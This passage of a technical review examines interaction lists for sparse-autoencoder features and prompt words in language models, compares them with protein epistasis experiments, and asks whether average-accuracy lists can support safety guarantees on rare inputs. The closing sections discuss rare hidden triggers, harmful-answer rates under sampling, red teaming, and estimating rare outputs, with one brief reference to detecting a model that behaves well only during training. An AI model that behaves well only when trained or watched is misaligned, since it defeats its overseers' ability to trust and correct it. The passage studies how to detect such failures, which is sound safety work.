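In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (October 2026) measured interactions among features learned by sparse autoencoders, rather than among words or heads. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and one token. They removed the contributions of random subsets of these features from the activation and ran the rest of the model. They left everything else in the activation unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features gives the model's ordinary output.

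Sixteen features have 65,536 combinations. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 per prompt, fitted a list on 256 of them and tested it on the other 128. Their measure, the SAE Additivity Residual, is

SAR_r = (Fourier weight above order r)/(variance),

or 1 minus the R² of the best list of order r. They estimate it from the errors on the 128 test combinations.

The residual also limits how badly a list can rank combinations. If a list puts two combinations in the wrong order, its errors on them differ by at least the true gap between their outputs. Squaring these differences and averaging over all pairs shows that the wrongly ordered pairs account for at most a share SAR_r of the sum of the squared gaps.

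The main experiments tested three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) on six tasks, for 18 settings in total. The tasks were copying a name, subject–verb agreement, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, identifying who receives an object, and comparing numbers. With 1,000 prompts per setting, the median first-order residual was between 0.015 and 0.082, so main effects explained about 92% to 98% of the variance. In Mistral-7B, pairwise interactions explained between 76% and 83% of the remaining variance on the copying, fact and recipient tasks.

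Adding pairs raised the average rank fidelity (the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs on the test combinations) from 0.978 to 0.996, with gains in all 18 settings. To check that the gains didn't come just from having more coefficients, Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples, which did worse in every setting. Main effects alone already ranked the combinations almost correctly, so the improvement matters mainly for picking the best combination. The average loss from picking the wrong one fell from 2.7% of the output's range to 0.5%.

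### Do the learned features matter?

The low residuals could come from the model rather than the dictionary, if the rest of the network responds almost linearly to any change of this size. Ma and colleagues tested this by rotating the coordinates, which replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures that span the same directions and have the same sum. The learned features had the lower median residual in all 18 settings. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was 0.022 with the learned features and 0.120 with the random mixtures. Two settings were nearly tied, at 0.0646 against 0.0656 and 0.021 against 0.024.

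This comparison with rotated coordinates is necessary for any claim about low order, since almost any function has low order in some coordinates. But by a rough calculation, switching off half of the rotated coordinates leaves a third of the original features with either a negative amount or more than their original amount, which never happens when whole features are removed. The rotated version may therefore have a higher residual partly because it produces stranger activations.

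The residuals are also much larger in earlier layers, between 0.11 and 0.32. In Llama-3.1 8B, main effects of features at layer 8 explain 68% of the variance on the number task, and adding pairs raises this to 90%. At layer 21, main effects alone explain 94%. More layers follow layer 8 than layer 21, so its features have more opportunities to interact. Random rotations showed the same trend in eight of nine comparisons, so the dictionary is not the main cause. However, the residual rises again near the end of Llama.

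The residual can also grow with the number of features. In a smaller Gemma model, the residual on the number task rose from 0.046 with 6 features to 0.087 with 20. A low residual for 16 features therefore doesn't guarantee a low one for all the active features together.

Adding features gave a very different result from removing them. Ma and colleagues took 16 directions from earlier work on steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to change a model's behaviour. They added 1,024 different combinations to Llama-3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on 1,400 difficult questions. Main effects explained only 36% of the variance. Including pairs raised this to 61% and rank fidelity from 0.587 to 0.779, but in some subjects, such as law, it made predictions for new combinations worse. The output is a count of correct decisions and the directions enter at different layers,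 both of which make interactions more likely. Even so, someone who chose a combination of steering directions by adding up their separate effects would often be wrong.

### Interactions inside the dictionary

A list of interactions can also come from the dictionary's weights. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) adds terms for products of two and three feature activations to the sum with which a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own direction, so all pairs share a small set of directions, typically 64. Each feature has one number for each shared direction, and a pair's weight on a direction is proportional to the product of its two features' numbers for that direction.

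Koromilas and colleagues examined the roughly 50 million pairs among the 10,000 most active features in GPT-2 small and found that 292,361 had a non-negligible weight. They had GPT-4o mini rate 70,000 pairs for how well the interaction matched a combination of the two features' meanings, and 12% scored above 0.9. In one example, a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature interact in text about Starbucks.

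This is the closest any of these studies comes to a list for a whole dictionary, but it describes how to rebuild an activation, not how features jointly affect the output. The evidence that the activations need these terms is also weak. In 12 comparisons on four models with up to 2 billion parameters, the reconstruction error was lower than the ordinary autoencoder's in three, equal in two and higher in seven. The main benefit was that single features identified a text's category better, by about 8 points on average on a standard score.

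The strength of a pair's weight had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often its features occur together. Koromilas and colleagues take this as a sign that the terms capture meaning rather than co-occurrence. It also implies that a pair with a large weight may rarely be active and so contribute little to the variance. In their steering test, they added the two features' ordinary directions, so its success provides little evidence about the pair terms.

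### AND and OR interactions

Quanshi Zhang and his collaborators developed another kind of list, based on the AND expansion, and added OR terms to shorten it. An OR term applies when at least one of its words is present. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this framework to study 50 open models, masking words in multiple-choice questions and recording the log-odds of the correct answer.

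One of their questions has nine words and four one-word options, or 13 variables in total. These variables give 8,192 masked versions of the question and 16,384 possible AND and OR terms. They report that the largest 3% to 5% of terms reproduce the outputs with little error, which would be about 490 to 820 terms for this question.

They then made trivial changes to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". When the change altered a model's answer, about half of the large interactions changed sign, and fewer than 7% kept both their sign and approximate size. Most large interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. An interaction list may therefore apply only to one exact wording of a prompt.

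There are reasons to doubt that the instability comes entirely from the models. Qin and colleagues justify treating the interactions as a model's own reasoning patterns partly by a theorem that the terms add up to the model's output on every masked input. But every function has an exact AND expansion, even a table of random numbers, so the theorem holds no matter how a network works. Evidence that the interactions are reasoning patterns has to come from how short the list of interactions is.

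The list is also not unique, because there are twice as many terms as masked inputs. Many combinations of AND and OR terms fit equally well, and the method picks a sparse one, so a slight change in the outputs could lead it to pick another. AND coefficients also amplify noise, especially at high order, which is consistent with Qin and colleagues' finding that high-order interactions were the least stable. Fitting a Fourier list to the same masked runs would show how much of the instability remains.

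### How far the results reach

Nearly all of these lists describe one prompt at a time. A SPEX list for a long passage takes about 40,000 runs, so lists for 1,000 passages would take about 40 million. Combining them into one description of the model is a separate problem that none of these studies solves.

These experiments also vary only what is already present in the prompt. Removing 16 active features tests 120 pairs, so 1,000 prompts test at most 120,000 pairs. A dictionary with 16,384 features has over a thousand times as many. The experiments cannot measure the effect of activating an absent feature, and the steering results suggest that adding features involves larger interactions than removing them.

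Random masking also limits these results. A passage missing half its words is unlike anything a model normally reads, so an R² measured on such passages may not hold for ordinary text. Ma and colleagues' intervention is milder. When they kept each feature with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5, pairs still improved the ranking in all nine settings they tried. When they removed only half of each contribution, the first-order residual fell in eight of the nine.

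Every language model for which these studies report R² has at most 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results, with a dash where a study evaluated its lists with a measure other than R².

| Study | Variables switched | Number of variables | Model runs | R², main effects | R², with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Words or sentences | 8 to over 1,000 | 16,000–43,000 per input | 29–84% | 48–100% |
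| Butler and colleagues, inputs | Words, sentences or image patches | 60–512 | 2 to 8 times n · log₂ n per input | – | 15–25% better than main effects |
| Butler and colleagues, heads | Attention heads | 96 | 5,000 per group of layers | – | – (accuracy after pruning) |
| Ma and colleagues, later layers | Active features | 16 | 384 per prompt | 92–98% | about 99% with pairs |
| Ma and colleagues, Llama layer 8, number task | Active features | 16 | 384 per prompt | 68% | 90% with pairs |
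| Ma and colleagues, steering | Added directions | 16 | 1,024 combinations, each on 1,400 questions | 36% | 61% with pairs |
| Koromilas and colleagues | None (fitted to recorded activations) | 16,384 | – | – | – (reconstruction error lower in 3 of 12 comparisons) |
| Qin and colleagues | Words in a question and its options | 13 in their example | 2^n per prompt | – | 100% with all terms, by construction |

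## What have biologists learned from listing genetic interactions?

Biologists have done the fullest test of interaction listing on a real system. They have measured all or most combinations for sets of up to 16 mutations in a protein, while the language-model studies mostly fitted their lists to samples of combinations.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a mutation replaces one of them. Epistasis means that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. To measure it, an experimenter picks n mutations, builds all 2^n versions of the protein, called genotypes, and tests how well each one works. The results form the full table of a real-valued function of n bits.

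### Effects from one starting point, or averaged over all

Geneticists describe such a table in two ways. Reference-based analysis measures every effect as a change from one genotype, usually the natural one. Its coefficients are those of the AND expansion. Background averaging averages a mutation's effect over every combination of the others. Its coefficients are Fourier coefficients, up to a factor that depends on the order of the interaction.

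The choice of starting point can change which terms appear. Suppose a protein works only if it has both of two mutations. If we start from the version with neither, there are no main effects, only a pair term of +1. If we start from the version with both, undoing either mutation has a main effect of −1, and a pair term of +1 corrects for counting the loss twice. The averaged expansion is the same from either starting point, and main effects account for two thirds of the variance.

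In *Should evolutionary geneticists worry about higher-order epistasis?*, Weinreich, Lan and colleagues (2013) collected 14 published systems in which researchers had measured every combination of a set of mutations. They computed averaged coefficients for 3 to 7 mutations at a time. In almost every system, the coefficients for three or more mutations were on average at least as large as those for pairs.

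That comparison depends on a scaling choice. They multiply each Fourier coefficient of order k by 2^k, so that it equals the average joint effect of the k mutations. The table shows how this changes the coefficients for their smallest system, three mutations in the enzyme lysozyme from game birds. The output is the enzyme's melting temperature in degrees Celsius, and the table omits signs.

| Order | Fourier coefficients | Share of variance | Scaled coefficients |
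|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.525, 1.275, 0.575 | 98.4% | 3.05, 2.55, 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.15, 0 | 1.4% | 0.8, 0.6, 0 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.1% | 0.6 |

On the scaled measure, the triple is as large as a typical pair, but it accounts for 0.1% of the variance. If five mutations had scaled coefficients of equal size at every order from 2 to 5, the terms above order 2 would together account for only 28% as much variance as the pairs.

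The scaling also magnifies noise. Measurement error contributes equally to every Fourier coefficient on average, so after scaling, its mean square is four times larger at each successive order. Weinreich and colleagues did not correct for this, so their finding shows that high-order joint effects can be large in particular genotypes, but not that they matter much across all genotypes.

### All 8,192 versions of a fluorescent protein

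Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan (2019), in *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein*, studied the 13 mutations that separate a blue fluorescent protein from a red one. They produced versions of the protein with all 8,192 combinations of these mutations in bacteria, sorted the cells by brightness, and sequenced DNA to see which versions were more common among the brightest cells than before sorting.

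Of the 8,192 averaged coefficients, 260 were statistically significant. They were most common at orders 3 and 4 and went up to order 7. Together they reproduced the measurements with an R² of 0.98, and the 48 most useful terms alone gave 0.94. All 92 terms of order 2 or less gave only 0.87, so the 48 included some terms of order 3 or higher.

The reference-based expansion did not produce a short list of terms that fit the data. With the blue protein as the reference, only 31 terms were significant, and their R² was −0.04, which is worse than predicting the average for every version. A reasonable fit needed all terms up to order 11.

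Poelwijk and colleagues point to the mutation V45A, which has a small average effect by itself (−0.08) but takes part in a three-way interaction of −0.29. These figures are joint effects, scaled as in the lysozyme table. Dividing the first by 2 and the second by 8 gives Fourier coefficients of about 0.04 in magnitude, so the main effect and the three-way interaction contribute similar amounts to the variance.

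### Removing the curve

A measured trait may be a curved function of an underlying quantity to which each mutation adds a fixed amount. The curve can produce high-order interaction terms from these additive effects, as a threshold on a model's score can. Geneticists call such interactions global, or nonspecific, epistasis, because the same curve affects every mutation.

Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, showed that a curved scale alone can produce interaction terms. They simulated five mutations with additive effects and applied a mild saturating curve to the output, and the expansion then contained terms up to order 4. To separate the effect of the scale from specific interactions, they plotted each genotype's output against the prediction from main effects. A curved scale bends the whole cloud of points, while specific interactions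 scatter points around the bend. They fitted the curve, removed its effect from the data and computed the expansion again.

They applied this to seven published datasets with five or six mutations each. Five of the seven had a curved scale. After the correction, all seven still had significant terms of order 3 or above, which accounted for 2.2% to 31.0% of the variation, with a mean of 12.7%. But the fitted curves could bend in only one direction, so they could not describe a measurement that levels off at both a floor and a ceiling.

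Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, used a curve that can. They add up the effects of a genotype's amino acids and their interactions to get a score s, then predict the output as

L + (U − L)/(1 + e^(−s)),

where L and U are the lowest and highest measurable values. This is the logistic function that turns a logit difference into a probability. It also has a physical reading: if a protein switches between a working and a non-working state, e^s is the ratio of time spent in the two.

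They reanalysed 20 datasets with 3 to 16 varied sites and 32 to 160,000 possible genotypes. They fitted each list on part of the data and computed R² on the rest. The table gives the median across datasets.

| Highest order in the list | R² without the curve | R² with the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

With pairwise interactions and the curve, R² was at least 0.92 in every dataset. Between 6 and 44 terms were enough for an R² of 0.9 in every dataset except one, whose creators had chosen its sites for their interactions. The curve has only two parameters but explains about four fifths of the variance that main effects leave unexplained.

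The curve helps most when the majority of genotypes are at the floor or ceiling of the measurement. In one antibody dataset, 99.9% of the 65,536 genotypes bound the target too weakly to measure. A model with only main effects had an R² of 0.01 without the curve and 0.97 with it.

### How simple are proteins?

Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) disputed that study's conclusions in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, a reply to its preprint. Their group had measured several of the datasets, including the antibody one.

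They first show that the choice of expansion does not affect the fit. Converting between reference-based and averaged terms never raises the order, so lists up to order K can express the same functions in either form. Ordinary least squares picks the function closest to the data, so the predictions and R² are identical. Park and colleagues had instead computed reference-based coefficients by subtracting a few individual measurements, a method that is very sensitive to noise. On 20 datasets, its median R² was below 0.2 at orders 1, 2 and 3.

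The algebra is right, so this part of the dispute is settled, but that does not make the coefficients equally good. Dupic and colleagues accept that estimates of the reference-based coefficients are often less accurate and biased. The equivalence also fails when the fit includes a penalty that favours short lists, which Park and colleagues use in their final version.

Variance may not be the right measure of an interaction's importance. For one antibody that binds influenza, Dupic and colleagues found that a list of interactions up to fifth order predicted held-out data best. Some of its fifth-order reference-based coefficients were as large as 0.5, with an error of about 0.005. Such a term changes the output by 0.5 in the 1 in 32 genotypes that carry all five mutations. By itself it would add less than 0.008 to the variance, and only 1/31 of that would appear at order 5 in the Fourier expansion.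 The term can therefore have a large effect on the antibody that evolved, which has all the mutations, while barely changing R².

They also object to the fitted curve, because many of the outputs are binding energies, which should add up without any correction. They simulated 12 sites with four pair interactions, all negative and all among the same four sites. A model with only main effects left a bend that looked like a measurement limit, so fitting a curve would have hidden real interactions. Park and colleagues ran simulations where this did not happen, including one with only third-order effects, which their method identified correctly. The two sets of simulations contain different kinds of interaction. Negative interactions that share sites make each further beneficial mutation help less, as a measurement limit would.

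Two accounts fit the data for the antibody with 99.9% of genotypes at the detection floor. Either each mutation adds a little binding energy, most of it too weak to detect, or the mutations do nothing until several occur together. Both accounts can predict the same measurements because an AND is also a threshold on a sum. Choosing between them requires a more sensitive measurement or independent knowledge of the physics.

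A protein's stability is the energy that keeps it folded. *The genetic architecture of protein stability* (2024) reports that adding up the energies of single mutations predicts stability very well, even when tens of mutations occur together, and that including interactions between pairs improves the predictions. A set of 34 mutations can combine into about 17 billion genotypes, but the model with pairs has only 596 parameters: a constant, 34 main effects and 561 pairwise interactions. The experimenters measured only a sample of the genotypes, so they could have missed a rare group that behaves differently.

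### How many measurements does a short list need?

Poelwijk and colleagues recovered their most important terms from a random sample of 6% to 11% of the 8,192 versions, using a method that looks for the shortest list of terms consistent with the data. Park and colleagues needed between 0.2% and 25% of genotypes to reach an R² of 0.9, with a median of 5%, excluding the three smallest datasets.

The number of genotypes needed varied between datasets, mainly for reasons other than the length of the list. In one antibody dataset, 99 random genotypes out of 65,536 were enough. A genotype that does not bind gives almost no information, so the dataset with 99.9% of genotypes at the floor needed about 16,000, even though ten main effects describe it. Park and colleagues suggest starting from several different working proteins and testing single and double mutations in each.

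A 2025 study of amyloid-β, the peptide that forms clumps in Alzheimer's disease, also focused on chosen combinations of mutations. *Massively parallel genetic perturbation suggests the energetic structure* reports measurements of 42,954 variants with up to eight mutations. Each pair of mutations appears in a median of 1,024 different genotypes, so the experimenters could average the interaction between the two mutations over many genetic backgrounds without building every combination.

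Working proteins alone can also reveal coefficients. If the output is 1 for a working genotype and 0 otherwise, then

f̂(S) = (share of genotypes that work) · (average of x^S over those that work).

Poelwijk and colleagues took the 2,032 versions at least as bright as the red parent, and averages over these versions closely matched the main effects and pairwise interactions they had measured. *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* (2025) proves a version of the formula for graded outputs, where each genotype's fitness is its probability of being drawn. The formula requires a uniform sample of working genotypes, and natural proteins are not a uniform sample because they share ancestors.

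Extrapolating to larger problems is risky. Park and colleagues fitted the number of terms needed for an R² of 0.9 as 5.4 · N^0.11, where N is the number of genotypes, and estimated about 10,000 terms for 100 sites with two amino acids each. But 100 sites have only 5,050 main effects and pairwise interactions. If these gave an R² above 0.9, as they did in the smaller datasets, the estimate would be at least twice too high. With their uncertainty of ±0.07 in the exponent, the estimate could be anywhere from under 100 terms to over a million.

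### When a few terms decide the outcome

Evolution usually changes a protein one mutation at a time, so biologists ask which sequences of single mutations keep it working at every step. The answer depends on comparing genotypes that differ by one mutation, and a small prediction error can reverse a comparison.

Five mutations in β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics, together raise resistance to one drug about 100,000-fold. They can occur in 120 orders, but resistance rises at every step in only 18 of them. With main effects alone, it would rise at every step in all 120. Weinreich and colleagues added the interactions back in stages, first those between pairs of mutations, then those among three, and so on. The number of orders in which resistance always rose fell by nearly the same amount at each stage, so the interactions added at each later stage mattered about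 as much as the pairs.

For the fluorescent protein, only about 136,000 of the 6.2 billion paths from blue to red stay at least as bright as the red parent at every step. *High-order epistasis shapes evolutionary trajectories* (2017) reports that in four datasets, ignoring terms of order 3 and above gives fitness within 15% of the full map. But low-order lists failed to describe the likely evolutionary paths in any dataset examined, even one where their fitness values were within 2.5% of the full map.

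The amino acid at a third site can reverse the interaction between two mutations. In the protein studied in *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* (2016), the mutations G41L and V54H reinforce each other when site 39 holds isoleucine and work against each other when it holds tyrosine or tryptophan.

Main effects can also block paths. Every path between the two natural forms of lysozyme passes through a version whose melting temperature is outside the range the enzyme can tolerate. This happens because the three mutations occur one at a time and their main effects have opposite signs. Weinreich and colleagues instead attribute it to mutations that raise the temperature in some genotypes and lower it in others, but in the eight temperatures they report, one mutation always raises it and the other two always lower it.

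### How a neural network differs

The largest protein experiments here varied a few dozen sites, so a list of all their main effects and pairwise interactions has hundreds of entries. With a million features, the list would be long even if no interactions beyond pairs were needed. The more useful precedent is that only a few dozen terms mattered in the protein experiments.

Biologists also do not have to choose their variables, because a site in a protein is the same site in every experiment, whereas a network's features depend on which dictionary is used.

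Physics helps explain why a protein's list of interactions is short. Poelwijk and colleagues note that the forces between atoms act mostly at short range, so distant parts of a protein must influence each other through a chain of local contacts. The stability experiments support this, since the strongest pair interactions were between amino acids that touch. A transformer has no comparable limit on which features interact, because attention can combine information from any two tokens in one step. Poelwijk and colleagues also suggest that evolution may favour proteins that it can reach through single mutations. Gradient descent has a similar advantage when a function's terms build on one another, and this may be a closer parallel to neural networks than the physical limit on proteins.

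Most of the protein stays fixed in these experiments, so its overall shape probably stays the same. Park and colleagues expect that higher-order interactions could appear in a library whose proteins fold into different shapes. A list of a neural network's interactions fitted to one prompt has the same limitation, because a different prompt may put the network in a different state.

In other ways, a network is easier to study. Researchers can set any combination of features without synthesising DNA, repeat a run exactly, and read the logits before the final nonlinearity instead of inferring the scale from the data. But biologists can check their lists against the protein's known three-dimensional structure, and an interaction between two amino acids is more credible if they touch. Researchers have no comparable independent evidence about which features in a language model should interact.

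## Does a list that is accurate on average cover rare inputs?

The protein experiments and most of the language-model studies measure a list's accuracy by its R², an average over inputs. A safety claim, such as that a model never helps anyone build a weapon, applies to every input, including those too rare to affect an average.

Suppose a score has variance 1 and a short list predicts it perfectly, except that the score jumps by 10 when 20 particular features are all on. Under fair coins this happens on one input in 2^20, or about one in a million. A list that omits the jump has a mean squared error of

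10² · 2^(−20) ≈ 0.0001,

so its R² is about 99.99%. Yet on one input in a million it is wrong by 10 standard deviations. If queries behaved like fair coins, a model that answered a billion of them a day would meet such an input about a thousand times daily.

The jump is even harder to find when features are rarer. If each feature is on independently in 1% of inputs, all 20 are on together with probability 10^(−40), so a test set of randomly sampled inputs would almost certainly miss the jump. But users don't write prompts at random, and someone could write one that turns on all 20.

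### Why the coefficients hide the jump

The jump is 10 times the AND of 20 bits, so its Fourier coefficient is 10/2^20, or about 0.00001, on each of the million subsets of the 20 features. The squares of these coefficients add up to about 0.0001, but their absolute values add up to 10. When all 20 features are on, every product equals 1, so the million terms add up to the full jump.

Estimating one of these coefficients from N random runs leaves an error of about 1/√N. Reducing the error to a tenth of the coefficient takes 4^20 runs, or about 1.1 trillion. Reducing it only to the size of the coefficient still takes about 11 billion runs.

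Looking for outliers takes far fewer runs. About 3 million random runs have a 95% chance of including the jump at least once, and an output 10 standard deviations from the list's prediction is easy to notice. Anyone who tests a list should therefore report its largest error as well as its R². The tests described earlier were too small for this, since the 10,000 new masks that Kang and colleagues used had only about a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-million input.

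### What exact low degree rules out

The jump can be this rare only because it has order 20. A function of degree at most d that is not zero everywhere is nonzero on at least a fraction 2^(−d) of inputs. Nisan and Szegedy's proof relied on this fact, which *A Near-Optimal Polynomial Distance Lemma Over Boolean Slices* (2025) also states. If each variable is instead on independently with probability p, the probability that the function is nonzero is at least λ^d, where λ is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

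We can prove the biased version by induction on the number of variables, much as *Two Structural Results for Low Degree Polynomials and Applications* (2014) does for polynomials over finite fields. Pick a 0/1 variable b and write the function as

f = g + b · h,

where g and h do not involve b. If h is zero everywhere, f does not depend on b and we can drop that variable. Otherwise h has degree at most d − 1, so by induction it is nonzero with probability at least λ^(d−1). Wherever h is nonzero, f takes different values at b = 0 and b = 1, so at least one of them is nonzero. The variable b takes that value with probability at least λ, which gives λ^d in total. For p up to 1/2, the AND of d features attains the bound.

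If a function and its list both have degree at most d, so does the difference between them. If each input bit is a fair coin flip and d = 3, a list that is exactly right on more than 7/8 of inputs is therefore right on all of them. The guarantee is weaker for rare features. If each feature is active with probability 0.0001, an omitted pair may matter on only one input in 100 million.

The theorem also requires the list to be exactly right, but measured coefficients always have some error. With 1,000 features there are about 500,000 terms of order 2 or less. Suppose the score has variance 1, and the errors in the coefficients are all equal and positive and together cause a mean squared error of 0.0001. When every feature is on, these errors add up to about 7. So the list can be wrong by about 7 standard deviations of the score on some input, even if R² is 99.99% and both the score and the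 list have degree 2.

If the degree is only approximately low, the theorem does not rule out the jump, because the jump adds only a tiny amount of high-order weight. The ε in the junta theorems allows the same kind of exception. For any ε above one in a million, a constant is an acceptable approximation to the AND of 20 features. We must set ε below 2^(−20) to force the junta to include those features, and the proof given earlier then allows it to depend on more than 10^74 variables.

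A stricter standard requires an approximation to be close on every input. The approximate degree of a function with output 0 or 1 is the lowest degree of any polynomial that stays within 1/3 of it on every input. The notes by Hatami include a bound showing that the AND of k features has approximate degree at least √(k/6), although a constant approximates it almost perfectly on average. The notes also imply that the exact degree is at most 1,296 times the eighth power of the approximate degree. So if a low-order formula is within 1/3 of a decision on every input, the decision's exact degree is bounded too. But checking a sample of inputs cannot establish that a formula is that close on all of them.

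### What enumerative safety requires

Enumerative safety calls for a complete list of features, which would support claims about every feature, but a safety guarantee has to hold on every input. In the example above, any 19 of the 20 features are harmless together, so checking each feature, pair and triple would not reveal the harmful combination.

We can measure interactions around a chosen background, such as a particular prompt, instead of averaging over all inputs. If we measure every AND coefficient up to order k from that prompt, the resulting list is exact, apart from measurement noise, on every input that differs from the prompt in at most k features, because each such output is a sum of coefficients on the list. This is a worst-case guarantee, but only for a small region. With 1,000 features, measuring the coefficients takes about 500,000 runs for k = 2 and 167 million for k = 3.

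Whether we see the jump depends on the background. If the background has 19 of the 20 features on, the jump is a main effect of size 10, but if it has none of them on, the jump appears only at order 20. So to choose a background, we need some idea of which inputs are dangerous. Outside the region around that background, the list may be useless, as when the reference-based list for the fluorescent protein predicted worse than a constant.

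### Testing under several distributions

If m test inputs drawn independently from a distribution produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate under that distribution is below about 3/m. Testing on other distributions can expose failures that were rare under the first. The table shows how often two triggers occur when each feature is on with probability p.

| p | All 20 features on | 10 features on and 10 others off |
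|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 0.7 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 6 million |
| 0.9 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 29 billion |

A hundred test inputs at p = 0.9 would almost certainly reveal the first trigger. No choice of p makes the second trigger more common than fair coins do. Giving each feature its own probability could make it more common, but we would have to know which features to favour.

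### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Importance sampling draws inputs from such a distribution and then corrects for the change. Suppose we know the 20 features and draw each of them with p = 0.9, leaving the rest as fair coins. The jump then occurs on 12% of inputs. We give each occurrence a weight of (0.5/0.9)^20, the ratio of its probabilities under the original and new distributions, and count every other run as zero. The average over all runs is an unbiased estimate of the original one-in-a-million probability. About 10,000 runs estimate it to within 3%, while direct sampling would need about 1.5 billion.

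Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods of this kind on transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated the probability that a given token would receive the highest score when the input tokens were drawn independently from one of eight distributions. They chose target tokens with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5), and measured those probabilities by running each model on 2^32 samples. Each method could use only 2^16 runs.

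One method used gradients to find which input tokens raised the target's score on average, then sampled those tokens more often. Another took a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those with a high target score, so it could also exploit interactions between tokens. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, and Wu and Hilton attribute this to those interactions. Neither would help much with the 20-feature jump, because the jump doesn't affect the score until all 20 features are on.

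Wu and Hilton's other approach estimates the probability of the rare output without searching for inputs that cause it. It takes the activation vector just before the final scores, splits it into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them across samples. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4 billion artificial activations. It was less accurate than importance sampling, but it could work where a search cannot. For example, nobody knows how to find an input with a chosen SHA-256 hash (a standard cryptographic scrambling of the input), yet we can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. The independence assumption may be wrong in the cases that matter, since a rare trigger is a departure from independence. Wu and Hilton suggest that better methods of this type might eventually detect a model that behaves well only during training.

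Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling on the same benchmark often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The earlier comparison had corrected such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead split a rare event into stages, each requiring a higher target score than the last, and multiplied the probabilities of passing from one stage to the next. Six stages that each keep a tenth of the samples reach a one-in-a-million event. Their method was less biased than the recombination method, which tended to overestimate, but it badly underestimated the probabilities of some tokens. They describe its results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

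*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) moved closer to the failures that people worry about by estimating, in stages, how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive answers. The method took as few as 200 evaluations. It needed only the model's replies, so Eshra and colleagues could test two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as well as ten open ones. The probabilities varied greatly between prompt distributions. The prompts came from a random mapping into a second model's tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

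A model can also give a rare output to a fixed prompt because it chooses its words at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose its highest-scoring word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by drawing answers from a version of the model steered towards harm and reweighting them. Harmless rewording of a request could change this probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt can be far off for its paraphrases.

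### Searching for the worst case and proving bounds

Red teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, can find a failing prompt, which is stronger evidence than any estimate. It does not show how common the failure is, and finding nothing may only mean that the search was poor. Wu and Hilton note that training a model against failures found by one search method generally protects it only weakly against other methods.

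We can use an interaction list to find inputs that it predicts will have a dangerous score, then try them on the model. But this finds only dangers that the list already describes, so it would miss the 20-feature jump, which the list does not include.

If the absolute values of all the omitted coefficients add up to at most η, the list is within η of the score on every input. Sampling cannot prove that they do, because the omitted coefficients may be too small and numerous to measure, so the bound has to come from the network's weights. One bilinear layer is easy to bound because its output in a given direction is a weighted sum of squares, which is at most the largest eigenvalue (or zero, if that eigenvalue is negative) times the squared length of the input. With several layers, each bound depends on the one before it, and the final bound may be far above any score the model produces. Most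 current models also contain operations that are harder to bound than a product.

### Inputs that no user would produce

Random masking has the opposite problem, since nearly all its test inputs are passages with about half their words missing. An original 500-word prompt is one of 2^500 possible inputs, so its effect on R² is negligible.

If the 20 features in the earlier example are words in a user's prompt, the jump occurs on the full prompt the user wrote. A list fitted to masked versions of the prompt misses the jump and still has an R² of 99.99%. We can catch this error by comparing the list's prediction with the model's output on the unmasked prompt. This takes only one extra run, so every masking study should include it.

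Masking fewer words keeps the inputs closer to real text, but then two given words are rarely missing together, so their interaction is harder to measure. Some methods for estimating rare outputs also rely on unnatural inputs. Wu and Hilton use strings of independently drawn tokens, and Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that the extreme activations their method finds may not correspond to any text.
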